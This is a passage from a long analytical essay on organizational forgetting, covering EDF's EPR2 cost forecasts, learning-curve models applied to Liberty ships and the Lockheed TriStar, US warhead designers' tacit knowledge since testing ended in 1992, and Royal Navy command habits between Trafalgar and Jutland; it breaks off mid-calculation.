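Some evidence suggests that EDF has learned to plan better. In 2023 a review committee under Hervé Guillou, a former head of the shipbuilder Naval Group, examined six EPR2 buildings and found that the design of three was not ready for detailed work. EDF held those three back until July 2024, although this delayed the programme. By contrast, it had launched the Flamanville project in 2006 with the detailed design barely begun. Deye's *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (2026) reported in October that Guillou's latest review found the programme on the right track. EDF planned to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, and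 in August it received permission to prepare the site at Gravelines, according to Euronews' *EDF authorised to prepare site for two new nuclear reactors at Gravelines* (2026).

During 2023 EDF's estimate for the six reactors rose from €51.7 billion to €67.4 billion, in 2020 prices and without financing, and the first start-up slipped from 2036 to 2038. The estimate assumes that costs will fall as EDF gains experience, from €23.6 billion for the pair at Penly to €18.1 billion for the next pair and €16.9 billion for the last, a 28% drop overall. The government office that oversees the programme called the schedule for the later pairs ambitious.

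France's history suggests that a fall of this size is possible. Chooz B1, the first reactor in the last series before Flamanville, took 142 months to reach fuel loading. Civaux 2, the last in that series, took 98 months, or 31% less. But the workers at Civaux came to the series from an industry already practiced in building reactors, while those at Penly will have experience only from Flamanville, if they have any.

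## How fast production knowledge fades: Liberty ships and the Lockheed TriStar

EDF's forecast that each pair of EPR2s will cost less than the last relies on learning by doing, which economists and engineers have measured since the 1930s. They have paid less attention to how fast the benefit fades when an organization slows or stops production, and they disagree widely on the rate. For American shipyards in the Second World War, published estimates range from a 97% loss in a year to no loss.

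### Adding forgetting to the learning curve

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), traces the idea to T. P. Wright, who reported in 1936 that aircraft took less labour and material to build as a factory made more of them. Wright's figures gave engineers a rule of thumb, that each doubling of past output cuts the cost of a unit by 20%. In symbols,

c = a·K^(−b),

where c is the cost of making one more unit and K is the organization's stock of experience. The constant a is the cost when K is 1, roughly the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply costs fall. A b of about 0.32 gives Wright's 20%, since 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.80.

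In the ordinary version, K is a count of everything the organization has ever made, so it can never fall. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed it to shrink:

K(t) = λ·K(t−1) + q(t−1).

K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier, and q(t−1) is the number of units made in that earlier month. λ (lambda) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The rate of knowledge depreciation, the share lost each month, is therefore 1 − λ. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and K is again the count of past output.

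Under the second equation, a factory working at a steady rate eventually stops improving even if production never stops, because each month's new experience only replaces what fades. K levels off at q/(1−λ), which is 25 months' output if 96% of experience survives each month and four months' output if 75% survives.

Forgetting is hard to detect in a factory with steady output, because the learning curve looks fairly ordinary with or without it. Benkard gives an example of data that would fit either a 20% learning rate without forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. To tell these apart, a researcher needs data from a factory whose output rises and falls sharply.

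### The wartime shipyards

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo vessel. According to Thompson (1999), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, 16 American yards built 2,699 of them in four years, by far the largest production run of a single class of ship. Because so many yards built the same design, economists could compare how quickly each improved.

Argote and her colleagues fitted their equations to monthly figures for the yards' labour and output, and looked for the λ that best explained the changes in productivity. They arrived at about 0.75. A yard that lost a quarter of its experience every month would have 0.75¹², or about 3%, left after a year without production. (Benkard says that early estimates of 0.75 to 0.85 a month imply that 5–15% survives a year, but compounding them gives 3–14%.)

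A loss of 97% in a year is hard to believe, even though high staff turnover makes fast forgetting less surprising than it would be in a settled workforce. The yards averaged about three and a half Liberty ships a month each, so by the formula a typical yard's experience would have levelled off at around fourteen ships, and almost nothing its workers learned in 1942 would have been of use in 1944.

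Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original records in the National Archives. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". The records were detailed enough for him to account for differences in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship needs more hours for each one, and a researcher who sees only the hours and the number of ships could easily mistake the increase for forgetting.

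César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025) puts Thompson's rate of knowledge loss at 3–6% a month, compared with 15–25% for Argote and her colleagues, according to the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Hidalgo adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year at Thompson's rate. That is right only at the top of the range. A loss of 6% a month compounds to 52% in a year, but 3% a month compounds to 31%, and Thompson's own summary allows for even less.

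Thompson had already questioned how much of the yards' improvement was learning. In an early version of his work, Thompson (1997) attributed virtually all the rise in labour productivity to investment in equipment, changes in quality, new production techniques and fuller use of capacity. He was more cautious in the published version (Thompson, 2001), which reports that including capital changes the estimates of learning and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality.

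Both findings affect the estimates of forgetting. Gains that came from new cranes would survive a pause in production, because the yard would still have the cranes. If a yard began welding more carefully after a run of faulty hulls, its hours per ship would rise even though its workers knew more than before.

### The TriStar's rising costs

The L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984, suits the question better because its production was irregular. Lockheed made only 250, and yearly output varied between 4 and 42 as demand for air travel rose and fell. The company gave Benkard its records of the labour hours for each aircraft, which were complete for the first 238.

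For the first 112 aircraft, the hours needed per aircraft fell by about 30% with each doubling of output, somewhat faster than Wright's rule. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, when output had recovered from a slump. An ordinary learning curve only falls, so it cannot explain this rise.

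Once Benkard added forgetting, the equation matched the rise, and the variation it left unexplained fell by more than three-quarters. The estimate of λ was 0.952 a month, which leaves 55% of experience after a year. But in 1978 Lockheed had begun building a shorter model, the TriStar 500, and Benkard found that only about 70% of experience carried over between the two. The first TriStar 500 therefore needed about 25% more labour than another aircraft of the older type would have. When Benkard accounted for this, the estimate of λ rose to 0.96, which leaves 61% after a year, because some of the apparent forgetting was due to the new model.

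Benkard tried an equation with no forgetting, in which costs jumped when Lockheed began making two models at once, and it fitted almost as well. But the novelty of the 500 can't explain the whole increase, because hours had started to rise before it appeared, and the 500 itself took more and more labour for about two years after its introduction. Something else was also raising costs, although it may not have been forgetting.

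Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler causes explain the TriStar's costs at least as well as forgetting does. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival, where they analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that the three built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of existing aircraft out of service. Aircraft out of service can affect production because an airline with a grounded aircraft may ask the manufacturer to take parts from unfinished ones. The model did not include forgetting, yet it followed the MD-80's costs closely, including a rise when output was increasing.

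When they applied the model to the TriStar, forgetting played a much smaller part than Benkard had found. They had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so this result is less certain than the MD-80 one. But Benkard had no direct data on materials either. *Learning and Forgetting* dismisses both strikes and shortages as explanations but gives evidence only about a strike. The estimated 39% yearly loss is therefore probably too high, though nobody can say by how much without Lockheed's records of missing parts.

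### Staff turnover and fading skill

Kleiner and colleagues also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, which they took as evidence that the organizations had forgotten little. However, supervisors had kept the lines going during the strikes and the same workers came back afterwards, whereas a company that lays people off may never get them back.

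Layoffs were especially damaging at Lockheed because of its contract with the machinists' union. Senior workers facing layoff could take the jobs of junior workers, who could displace others in turn. When the company hired again, it had to fill vacancies from within where it could. At aircraft makers with this kind of contract, a single opening could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. As a result, even workers who stayed at Lockheed throughout could end up in jobs they had never done.

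In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) measured the effects of turnover and fading skill separately in ambulance companies. Both contributed to forgetting, and turnover had about twice the effect of fading skill.

Individual workers do forget, though. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours taking apart and assembling a mechanical device, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the time they had been away together explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the 31 people who gave usable results. This lends some support to the second equation, in which an organization with more experience loses more of it each month.

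A company that keeps paying its staff through a production gap avoids the larger of these two losses, but it also has to give them something to practise on, as Pantex did, to avoid the smaller one.

### Two years without production

Suppose that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of experience, so b is about 0.32, and that a factory has a K of 1,000 when production stops for two years. If it keeps 61% of its experience each year, as Benkard's estimate implies, then

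K = 1,000 × 0.61² ≈ 372,

and unit cost rises by a factor of (372/1,000)^(−0.32) ≈ 1.37. The first unit after the gap costs about 37% more than the last one before it.

If the factory keeps 75% each month, as Argote and her colleagues estimated, then

K = 1,000 × 0.75²⁴ ≈ 1,

and unit cost rises by a factor of (1/1,000)^(−0.32) ≈ 9.1. The rates that Hidalgo attributes to Thompson give answers on either side of Benkard's.

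| Experience kept | Basis | K after two years | Unit cost after the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Thompson's lowest case | 1,000 | unchanged |
| 97% a month | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | 481 | 26% higher |
| 61% a year | Benkard | 372 | 37% higher |
| 94% a month | Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | 227 | 61% higher |
| 75% a month | Argote and colleagues | 1 | about nine times as high |

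Few programmes would survive a ninefold rise in cost, though many could absorb one of 37%. K was 1 at the factory's first unit, so the ninefold rise means that two idle years have erased everything the factory learned. After a third idle year, the formula gives a cost three times that of the first unit. This makes little sense, because a factory that still has its old drawings and some of its old tools should not be worse off than one that has never made the product.

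The two-year calculation goes wrong by using λ for a purpose it doesn't suit. Argote and her colleagues estimated λ from monthly changes in yards that were busy building ships, but the calculation raises it to the 24th power. It also assumes that all experience fades at one constant rate. More plausibly, workers lose their rhythm within weeks but remember the basic method of building a ship for decades. A λ estimated from short-term changes would mostly reflect the loss of rhythm.

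Even Benkard's rate gives absurd results over a long enough gap. With b at 0.32, if Rocketdyne had kept 61% of its production knowledge each year, its first Delta engine after the 21-year gap would have cost about 28 times as much as the last one before it. If it had kept 75% each month, the engine would have cost more than ten billion times as much. Some production knowledge evidently lasts, so the equations would need a floor below which K cannot fall.

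RAND's estimates for the F-22, which drew on real restarts, offer a rough check for shorter gaps. RAND estimated that each aircraft would cost 27% more after a full shutdown than with continuous production. This is an average over the whole order, so the first few would have cost considerably more. Still, 27% is far closer to 37% than to a ninefold increase.

The 37% figure is also flawed because it combines Benkard's rate of forgetting with Wright's rate of learning. Benkard estimated the two together and found that TriStar labour fell by about 35% with each doubling of experience, which corresponds to a b of 0.63. At that value, the same two-year gap raises the cost by about 86%. Taking the forgetting rate from one study and the learning rate from another can put the estimated cost increase off by a factor of two.

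The equations can also be used to compare stopping a line with keeping it going slowly, as the makers of the Stinger did with their foreign orders. If a line has long made 24 units a year and keeps 96% of its experience each month, K levels off at 50. After two years without production, K is about 19 and costs are up 37%. If the line makes four units a year instead of stopping, K is about 24 and costs are up 26%. By this estimate, a slow line does surprisingly little to keep people in practice. In a similar result, Benkard calculated that building a single model of TriStar at 40 a year instead of 20 would have cut the average labour per aircraft by 13%. But the equations leave out the suppliers and experienced workers that a slow line keeps.

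### One missing step

K is a single quantity, so the model treats all parts of an organization's experience as interchangeable. This is a reasonable simplification for an airliner. Benkard tested a version in which workers sometimes learned from doing a task and sometimes didn't, and the results hardly changed, because building an aircraft involves so many tasks that the random differences average out. The averaging works as long as each gap in the workers' knowledge only adds some hours of work.

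The model does not work if the product depends on one step that only one person knows how to do. When that person retires, the factory can no longer make the product, and nobody can say what a unit costs until the factory rediscovers the step. Yet K hardly changes, so the equations predict almost the same cost as the day before. Y-12 was in much this position with Fogbank, except that nobody had ever known the missing fact.

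## Warhead designers who have never seen a test

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. A designer who finished ten years of training that year would be about 70 now, so most of the people who judge whether American warheads would work have never seen one tested. The laboratories kept employing designers, whereas the plant that made Fogbank stopped making it. But for 34 years no designer has been able to check a judgment about a whole weapon by exploding one.

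MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which dies out if designers have no successors to pass it to. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would then have to do something like reinvent them, even with all the documents. They added that a test ban could cause some of this loss without any disarmament.

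Much of their evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, mostly conducted between 1989 and 1991. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they reveal how designers work but little about any particular weapon. The version of the article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) quotes the interviews at length.

### Judgment where the codes fall short

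By the late 1980s designers relied heavily on computer programs, which they call codes, of 100,000 to a million lines each. The physics was well established, but no computer could calculate all of it, so the codes had to approximate some things and leave others out. One interviewee thought the codes accounted for at most 95% of what happened, and sometimes only half. Designers compared each code with the results of past tests and adjusted it to fit. Even so, they counted a prediction as pretty good if the energy released came within 25% of it, and sometimes nobody knew why a code gave the right answer.

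Designers used judgment to cover the difference. They had a sense of which parts of a code to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. At Livermore they ruled on 150 to 200 reports of nicked or scratched parts a month for each type of weapon. Discarding or fully testing every such part would have cost too much, so they had to decide which flaws were harmless, as somebody once did with the misplaced hole in the F-1 engine.

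One designer had tried to write all this down in a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Interviewees thought that a recruit who knew the right physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One counted about fifty good designers in the country, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another put the current number at about seventy. Younger designers took their results to senior designers who had been through tests, and colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production. A designer at Livermore told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that he had seen men cry over how colleagues received their proposals.

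Factories depended on tacit knowledge too. One source quoted in the article wrote that documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Another listed reasons why a remade weapon would differ from the original, including new staff, substitute materials and new safety rules. More than ten years later, the new Fogbank failed for similar reasons.

### How tests disciplined judgment

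A test left much unexplained. The explosion destroyed nearby instruments almost at once, and designers could not put instruments where they most wanted to measure without stopping the weapon from working. So they mostly learned the combined result of everything that happened, which several models might explain equally well. One designer warned that a model could look right in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another.

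But a test did show whether the weapon had worked, much as a smoking wall showed that a TEA laser worked. Designers could argue for months about why a weapon had failed, but they had far less room to dispute the failure itself, even when someone senior had approved the weapon.

The older interviewees remembered a time without this check, when the United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. During the pause, staff came to trust their calculations more, especially after some senior people left. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left", one said. After the pause, the laboratories commissioned a test of how ageing affected weapons. It showed that they had severely underestimated the effects, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

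This episode is the best evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because the return of testing showed that staff had become surer of their codes without the codes becoming more accurate. It is weaker evidence that anyone's skill had decayed, because designers who had kept testing new weapons might have made the same mistake until somebody tested an old one. The interviewees were also recalling events from about thirty years earlier. They believed they now understood the phenomenon that had surprised them, though they described the weapons of that period as more forgiving than later ones.

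In 1993, a year after the last American nuclear test, Los Alamos marked its fiftieth anniversary by gathering 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One expected that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if they had designed the weapons themselves or wanted to please someone in Washington. The same speaker suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. Nobody disagreed in the published record of the discussion.

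People who had spent their careers on tests had an interest in saying that tests were indispensable. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that readers might want to treat their testimony with some scepticism, since some of it had been part of a campaign against a test ban.

### From lost judgment to reinvention

They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the designers' own account of their importance, including some from the wartime history of Los Alamos. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists understood the relevant physics well in 1943 but had badly underestimated how much work it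 would take to build a working bomb.

The spread of the bomb to other countries also suggests that a good description of a weapon is not enough to copy it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description and diagram from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that both ended up doing something closer to reinvention.

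Iraq is a more doubtful example. It ran its programme from about the mid-1970s to 1991, searched the open literature thoroughly, and bought much of its equipment from Western companies. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people for its slow progress. But Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the country never produced enough nuclear material for a weapon, so it would probably not have had one by 1991 even with excellent designers.

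MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for long enough, say two generations, people would have to partly reinvent them to build them again. They qualified this conclusion substantially. A later team would know that the weapons were possible, which the first team did not, and this would encourage it and help it focus. The nuclear power industry and conventional weapons makers would keep some of the relevant skills alive. A basic weapon might also need much less judgment than the highly refined American ones that the interviewees had worked on, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a simpler route to a crude one.

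These qualifications mainly concern whether a country could make the weapons again. They do much less to address the worry about a test ban, which is that a future generation will have to vouch for refined old weapons based on calculations it cannot fully check.

### Two replies

The Nth Country Experiment seems at first to refute the argument. The laboratory at Livermore began it in 1964 to find out whether a country without secret information could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory gave the job to three young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience, and allowed them only unclassified sources. They finished in 1967 without having apprenticed to anyone, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged their design credible.

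However, the physicists had produced only a paper design. Nobody built it, and they did not have to obtain materials, set up a factory or train workers. They also had help that a real newcomer would lack. When they described an experiment they wanted to run, experienced laboratory staff worked out what the result would have been. This spared them the failed experiments that take up so much time in a real programme, and it gave them some of the laboratory's own judgment. The experiment is good evidence that able people could get a long way towards a first design using open literature, but it has little bearing on whether their successors could tell if a complicated weapon still worked after 40 years in storage.

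Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, raised a different objection in 2007, arguing that no small group of designers holds the essential knowledge, because people in many specialties each have part of it. An organization can therefore lose the ability to work across those specialties as well as the skills within them. But Sims also argued that the laboratories developed new tacit knowledge when they turned to looking after ageing weapons, so skill had changed more than it had vanished.

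The history of the first moratorium gives Sims some support. Designers who tested regularly were badly wrong about how warheads age. Their successors have never seen a test, but they have spent three decades studying ageing and may well judge it better than designers who saw dozens of tests.

It is less clear that the new skill can replace the old. A specialist in ageing can say how a part has changed since 1985, but someone still has to predict whether the weapon would explode as intended with the changed part. Sims's point about working across specialties also implies that a laboratory could keep all its experts and still lose some of its skill. Refurbishing old warheads gives the experts some practice at working together. Los Alamos and four other sites recently finished updating the W88, a submarine warhead, in a programme that began in 2012, and a manager at Los Alamos said that much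 of the work was entirely new to the laboratory.

### Simulation and laboratory experiments

The American programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them is called Stockpile Stewardship. According to Gusterson in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, it originated at a two-day meeting that was going badly for the directors of the weapons laboratories. One of them finally volunteered that they could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received as much money as they had while testing. The programme began with $4.5 billion a year and later grew to over $8 billion.

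The money paid for computers and for machines that reproduce parts of what happens in a weapon. One at Los Alamos X-rays mock weapon components, made with another metal in place of plutonium, as explosives crush them. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, a giant laser, produces small fusion reactions. In Nevada, staff experiment on real nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists use the measurements to improve their computer codes, which they check against the old tests and then use to judge whether a change in an ageing weapon matters. Livermore's newest supercomputer for this work, El Capitan, can perform 2.79 quintillion calculations a second, and NNSA told Congress in 2025 that it was running full three-dimensional simulations of weapons.

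These codes must be far better than the ones designers complained about in the 1980s, but it is hard to know how much better. Designers in the testing era would not use a new code until it could predict the results of earlier tests. Their successors can do the same, but the collection of tests has not grown since 1992, and the more often people adjust codes to match the same results, the less a match proves. Laboratory experiments supply new evidence, and a code that fails to predict one of them is wrong somewhere. But each experiment covers only part of what happens in a weapon, so a code could predict them all and still be wrong about how the parts combine.

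Experiments can also take years to produce results. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its magazine an X-ray experiment that began in 2017 and took eight years of setbacks to complete. In September 2025, researchers at another of the lab's facilities filmed plutonium in motion for the first time since 2007, and one of the lead scientists had been working on that series of experiments since 2016. A physicist who has to wait eight or nine years to check a prediction will not check many in a career.

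### Teaching and recording what is left

Training a designer takes about as long as it used to. A physicist at Los Alamos says that people in weapons design need five to ten years to become truly productive, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees gave almost exactly the same figure. But the earlier designers spent some of those years learning from tests whether they were right, so the two groups may not mean quite the same thing by a trained designer.

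The main training course at Los Alamos, called TITANS, takes 10 to 15 employees at a time, who study for up to 20 hours a week for three years. The head of the theoretical design division is one of the teachers. New staff can also practise on a real project, since the laboratory is designing the W93, which it calls the first new American nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. Engineers on the W93 are recording each decision and the reasons for it. If they also record the options they rejected, they will preserve information that the makers of most old products never wrote down.

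The laboratory is also trying to recover older knowledge. Its classified library holds tens of millions of items, and staff estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents. An AI search tool called Terrier now covers more than two million of them. When a researcher asks a question, it returns passages from relevant documents instead of composing a general answer. This should help people find lost records, but it can't recover knowledge that nobody wrote down.

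For that, a small team films experienced staff, many of them close to retirement, explaining how they work and make decisions. It has made more than 100 recordings in eight years. The films may well capture reasons and stories that were never written into a report. But the effort started late. Someone retiring at 65 in 2026 was 31 when testing stopped, and most of the people who led tests were older than that. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, says that knowledge used to pass "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone".

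These accounts all come from the laboratory's own magazine, and the laboratory has good reason to present its training favorably. The magazine reports that new employees like the courses and that one online guide saves each of them 55 hours of searching, but neither shows whether the students' judgment is as good as their teachers' was.

### Calls to test again

In 2024 Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, argued that the United States should test new weapons in the real world rather than rely only on computer models. Brandon Williams, Trump's nominee to run NNSA, told senators in April 2025 that he would not recommend explosive tests, though the decision was above his pay grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. That autumn Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis"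 with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

Officials have since defended the existing methods while leaving the choice to Trump. Williams said in January 2026 that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with him about testing, as Salem (2026) reported in *NNSA's Williams*. In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the country did not need explosive tests, but he and Williams acknowledged that the president could order them anyway, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026). David Beck, a nominee to head NNSA's weapons programmes, told the Senate that the agency's computing tools allow it to develop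 the future stockpile without underground explosions.

Stockpile Stewardship began as a way to maintain weapons that had already been tested. Williams (2026) told a House committee in April that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The more a new weapon differs from tested ones, the more its designers must rely on computer codes in conditions where nobody has checked them. Older designers were worried about this in 1993.

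Resuming tests would not quickly restore the old kind of judgment either. Designers in the 1980s learned from a steady series of explosions, and their successors would learn little from a single test beyond whether one weapon worked. The country would also have to relearn how to run tests, with few people left who had ever directed one. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought other countries would follow the United States and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. If they are right, the United States could lose an advantage by returning to testing, even as its own designers learned from it.

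American officials also worry that other nuclear powers are already testing. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the government set off ordinary explosives underground to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests, which it suspects China of conducting in secret.

### Erosion as an aim

Supporters of disarmament can see the same loss of skill as progress. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of people, materials, institutions and ideas. To make disarmament hard to reverse, a country has to dismantle the whole system, and the erosion of tacit knowledge is part of that process. On this view, a laboratory that films its retiring experts also keeps rearmament easy.

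MacKenzie and Spinardi took no position on whether disarmament was desirable, but they explained how lost knowledge could help it last. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because a government that wanted its weapons back would need time to relearn how to make them, and other countries might notice before it succeeded. They thought lost knowledge would help only alongside strict control of nuclear materials and a lasting change in what governments saw as their interests.

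A test ban can slow the development of new weapons even while the old ones remain. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaigning groups, says that the ban on testing "impedes the development of new and more advanced nuclear warhead designs". The ban does not prevent new weapons altogether, as the W93 shows, but designers who cannot test have good reason to stay close to designs their predecessors tested.

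Losing the skill before giving up the weapons is harder to defend, even for someone who wants them gone. A country in that position would still have its arsenal but less reason to trust its experts' judgments about it. A serious accident or an unexplained fault could then strengthen the case for testing again. A government that decided to disarm would also need some of these experts for years, to keep the weapons safe until workers had dismantled the last one.

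## The Royal Navy's command skill between Trafalgar and Jutland

After Horatio Nelson defeated a French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, Britain's Royal Navy did not fight another major fleet battle on the open sea until 31 May 1916, when it met the German High Seas Fleet off Jutland in Denmark. That gap is more than three times as long as American warhead designers have gone without a test. The navy's officers at Jutland were excellent seamen, and many had fought in small wars around the empire, but none had served under anyone who had commanded in a major fleet battle.

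At Jutland the British had 28 modern battleships to the Germans' 16, but they lost more ships and more than twice as many men, and the German fleet escaped. Britain won strategically, because its fleet still controlled the North Sea afterwards. In *The Rules of the Game* (1996), Andrew Gordon argues that so many British officers let chances pass during the battle because, over a century of peace, the navy had lost the habit of acting without orders.

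### From Nelson's captains to the signal book

Nelson's captains knew beforehand what he wanted, so he made only three signals at Trafalgar, according to Naval Gazing's *Jutland The Rules of the Game*. Flag codes with larger vocabularies later let admirals send much more detailed orders. By the end of the nineteenth century, a fleet on exercise might use dozens of signals, and the navy judged captains on how precisely they obeyed them. The method worked well in peacetime, when there was no gunfire to cut down the masts or smoke to hide the flags.

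Gordon ends his book with 28 observations, which Rielage lists in full in *Book Review*. Several explain how this happened. Signal traffic grows to fill the available capacity, and people measure that capacity by how much a senior officer can send rather than how much a junior can take in. Officers who expect a signal at every turn have little reason to learn the doctrine that would let them manage without one. Peacetime training also favours basic skills, which are easier to teach and measure. Gordon writes that "every proven military incompetent has previously displayed attributes which his superiors rewarded". Gordon calls the opposing types of officer "regulators" and "rat catchers", according to Davis in *Senior Leaders Review*.

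If Gordon is right, this loss differed from the one at the Fogbank plant, where people stopped doing the work. The navy practised command every year, but in a form that suited exercises, and it promoted the people who were good at that form.

### Tryon and the Victoria

Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon tried to restore initiative after he took over the Mediterranean Fleet in 1891. He thought signalling would be too slow in battle and would probably break down. Under his "TA" system the flagship simply manoeuvred and the other divisions followed, ready to act for themselves if they saw an opening.

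On 22 June 1893 Tryon's fleet was steaming in two parallel columns, six cables (about 1,200 yards) apart. He ordered the columns to reverse course by turning towards each other. An officer of his flagship, the Victoria, later told a court martial that the columns needed to be about ten cables apart for this turn. The Camperdown, leading the other column under Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, rammed the Victoria, which sank with Tryon and hundreds of others.

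Several officers had seen the danger. Markham thought Tryon must intend to circle outside his column. According to the Evening Post's *The Naval Disaster*, he testified that he had often understood Tryon's manoeuvres only after Tryon explained them, which may be why he went along with another puzzling order. The Evening Post reported a few days later that Captain Noel, who commanded another ship, believed the manoeuvre was impossible and hoped to the last that Markham would disobey. The Victoria's captain admitted that he should have reversed the ship's screws without orders. The Wanganui Chronicle's *The Naval Disaster* reports him as saying that he would have done so if Tryon had not been present.

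Tryon had ordered the turn by signal and misjudged the distance, so the accident was not a failure of the TA system. One witness said Tryon had admitted the collision was entirely his fault. Drawing on Gordon, The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"* points out the irony that the captains' hesitation was what Tryon had been trying to cure. But the argument afterwards was about whether Markham should have disobeyed. Those who favoured obedience won, and reform stopped for decades.

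The testimony also suggests a weakness in Tryon's method. His captains often did not know what he was doing, whereas Nelson's could act without signals because they understood his intentions. John Jellicoe and Hugh Evan-Thomas, who both served in the Mediterranean Fleet in those years, held important commands at Jutland.

### Evan-Thomas's late turn

Jellicoe commanded the whole British fleet at Jutland. Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty led an advance force of six battlecruisers, which were fast ships with big guns and thin armour. Four of the most powerful battleships in the world, commanded by Evan-Thomas, had joined him on loan from Jellicoe about a week before he sailed. Beatty's own captains knew to follow the flagship's movements, according to the online essay *Signaling*. But Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland* points out that Beatty had not met Evan-Thomas to discuss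 tactics or made sure he received the force's standing orders.

That afternoon the battleships were about five miles from Beatty's flagship, the Lion, and both were heading north to join Jellicoe. When a scouting cruiser reported the enemy, Beatty decided to turn south-south-east to get between the Germans and their base. The signals in this timeline come from the logs of Evan-Thomas's flagship, the Barham, and of a ship with his destroyers. Hansard's *Battle of Jutland* (1927) records a minister reading them to Parliament.

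| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.30 | The Lion tells the Barham by searchlight to prepare a submarine screen for a turn to south-south-east |
| 2.32 | Beatty's battlecruisers turn |
| 2.34 | The Barham tells its own destroyers to prepare for the same turn |
| 2.37 | The Barham receives the order to turn, by flags |
| About 2.40 | Evan-Thomas's battleships turn |

The incident at Jutland that most closely fits Gordon's argument is Evan-Thomas's delay in following Beatty. Judging by his flagship's log, Evan-Thomas knew the new course by 2.34 and had warned his destroyers about it. His flag captain was urging him to follow Beatty. He lacked only the order to carry out the turn, and he kept heading away from Beatty until he received it. The log seems to contradict his postwar explanation, given in the newspaper report *Jutland Again*, that he could not follow because the signals had not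 reached him.

Beatty's staff made the delay more likely. The battlecruiser Tiger was supposed to repeat the Lion's flag signals to the battleships by searchlight but did not, apparently because the earlier turn north meant it was no longer the nearest ship. The Lion had signalled the Barham by searchlight at 2.30, so someone could have used the same method two minutes later. Evan-Thomas also seems to have mistaken Beatty's turn for another zigzag against submarines, and a message about a submarine screen would have done little to correct him. A hand-kept log may be a minute or two out, which is a large error when the delay was only about eight minutes.

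Wavell Room puts the resulting gap at almost 15 miles, which looks too high. Even if the two forces had steamed in opposite directions at 22 knots each, the gap would have grown from five nautical miles to just under 11 in eight minutes.

The delay was still costly. The Germans were about 16,000 yards from Beatty at 4 p.m. If they were directly to one side of him, battleships five nautical miles (about 10,000 yards) behind him would have been

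√(16,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 19,000 yards

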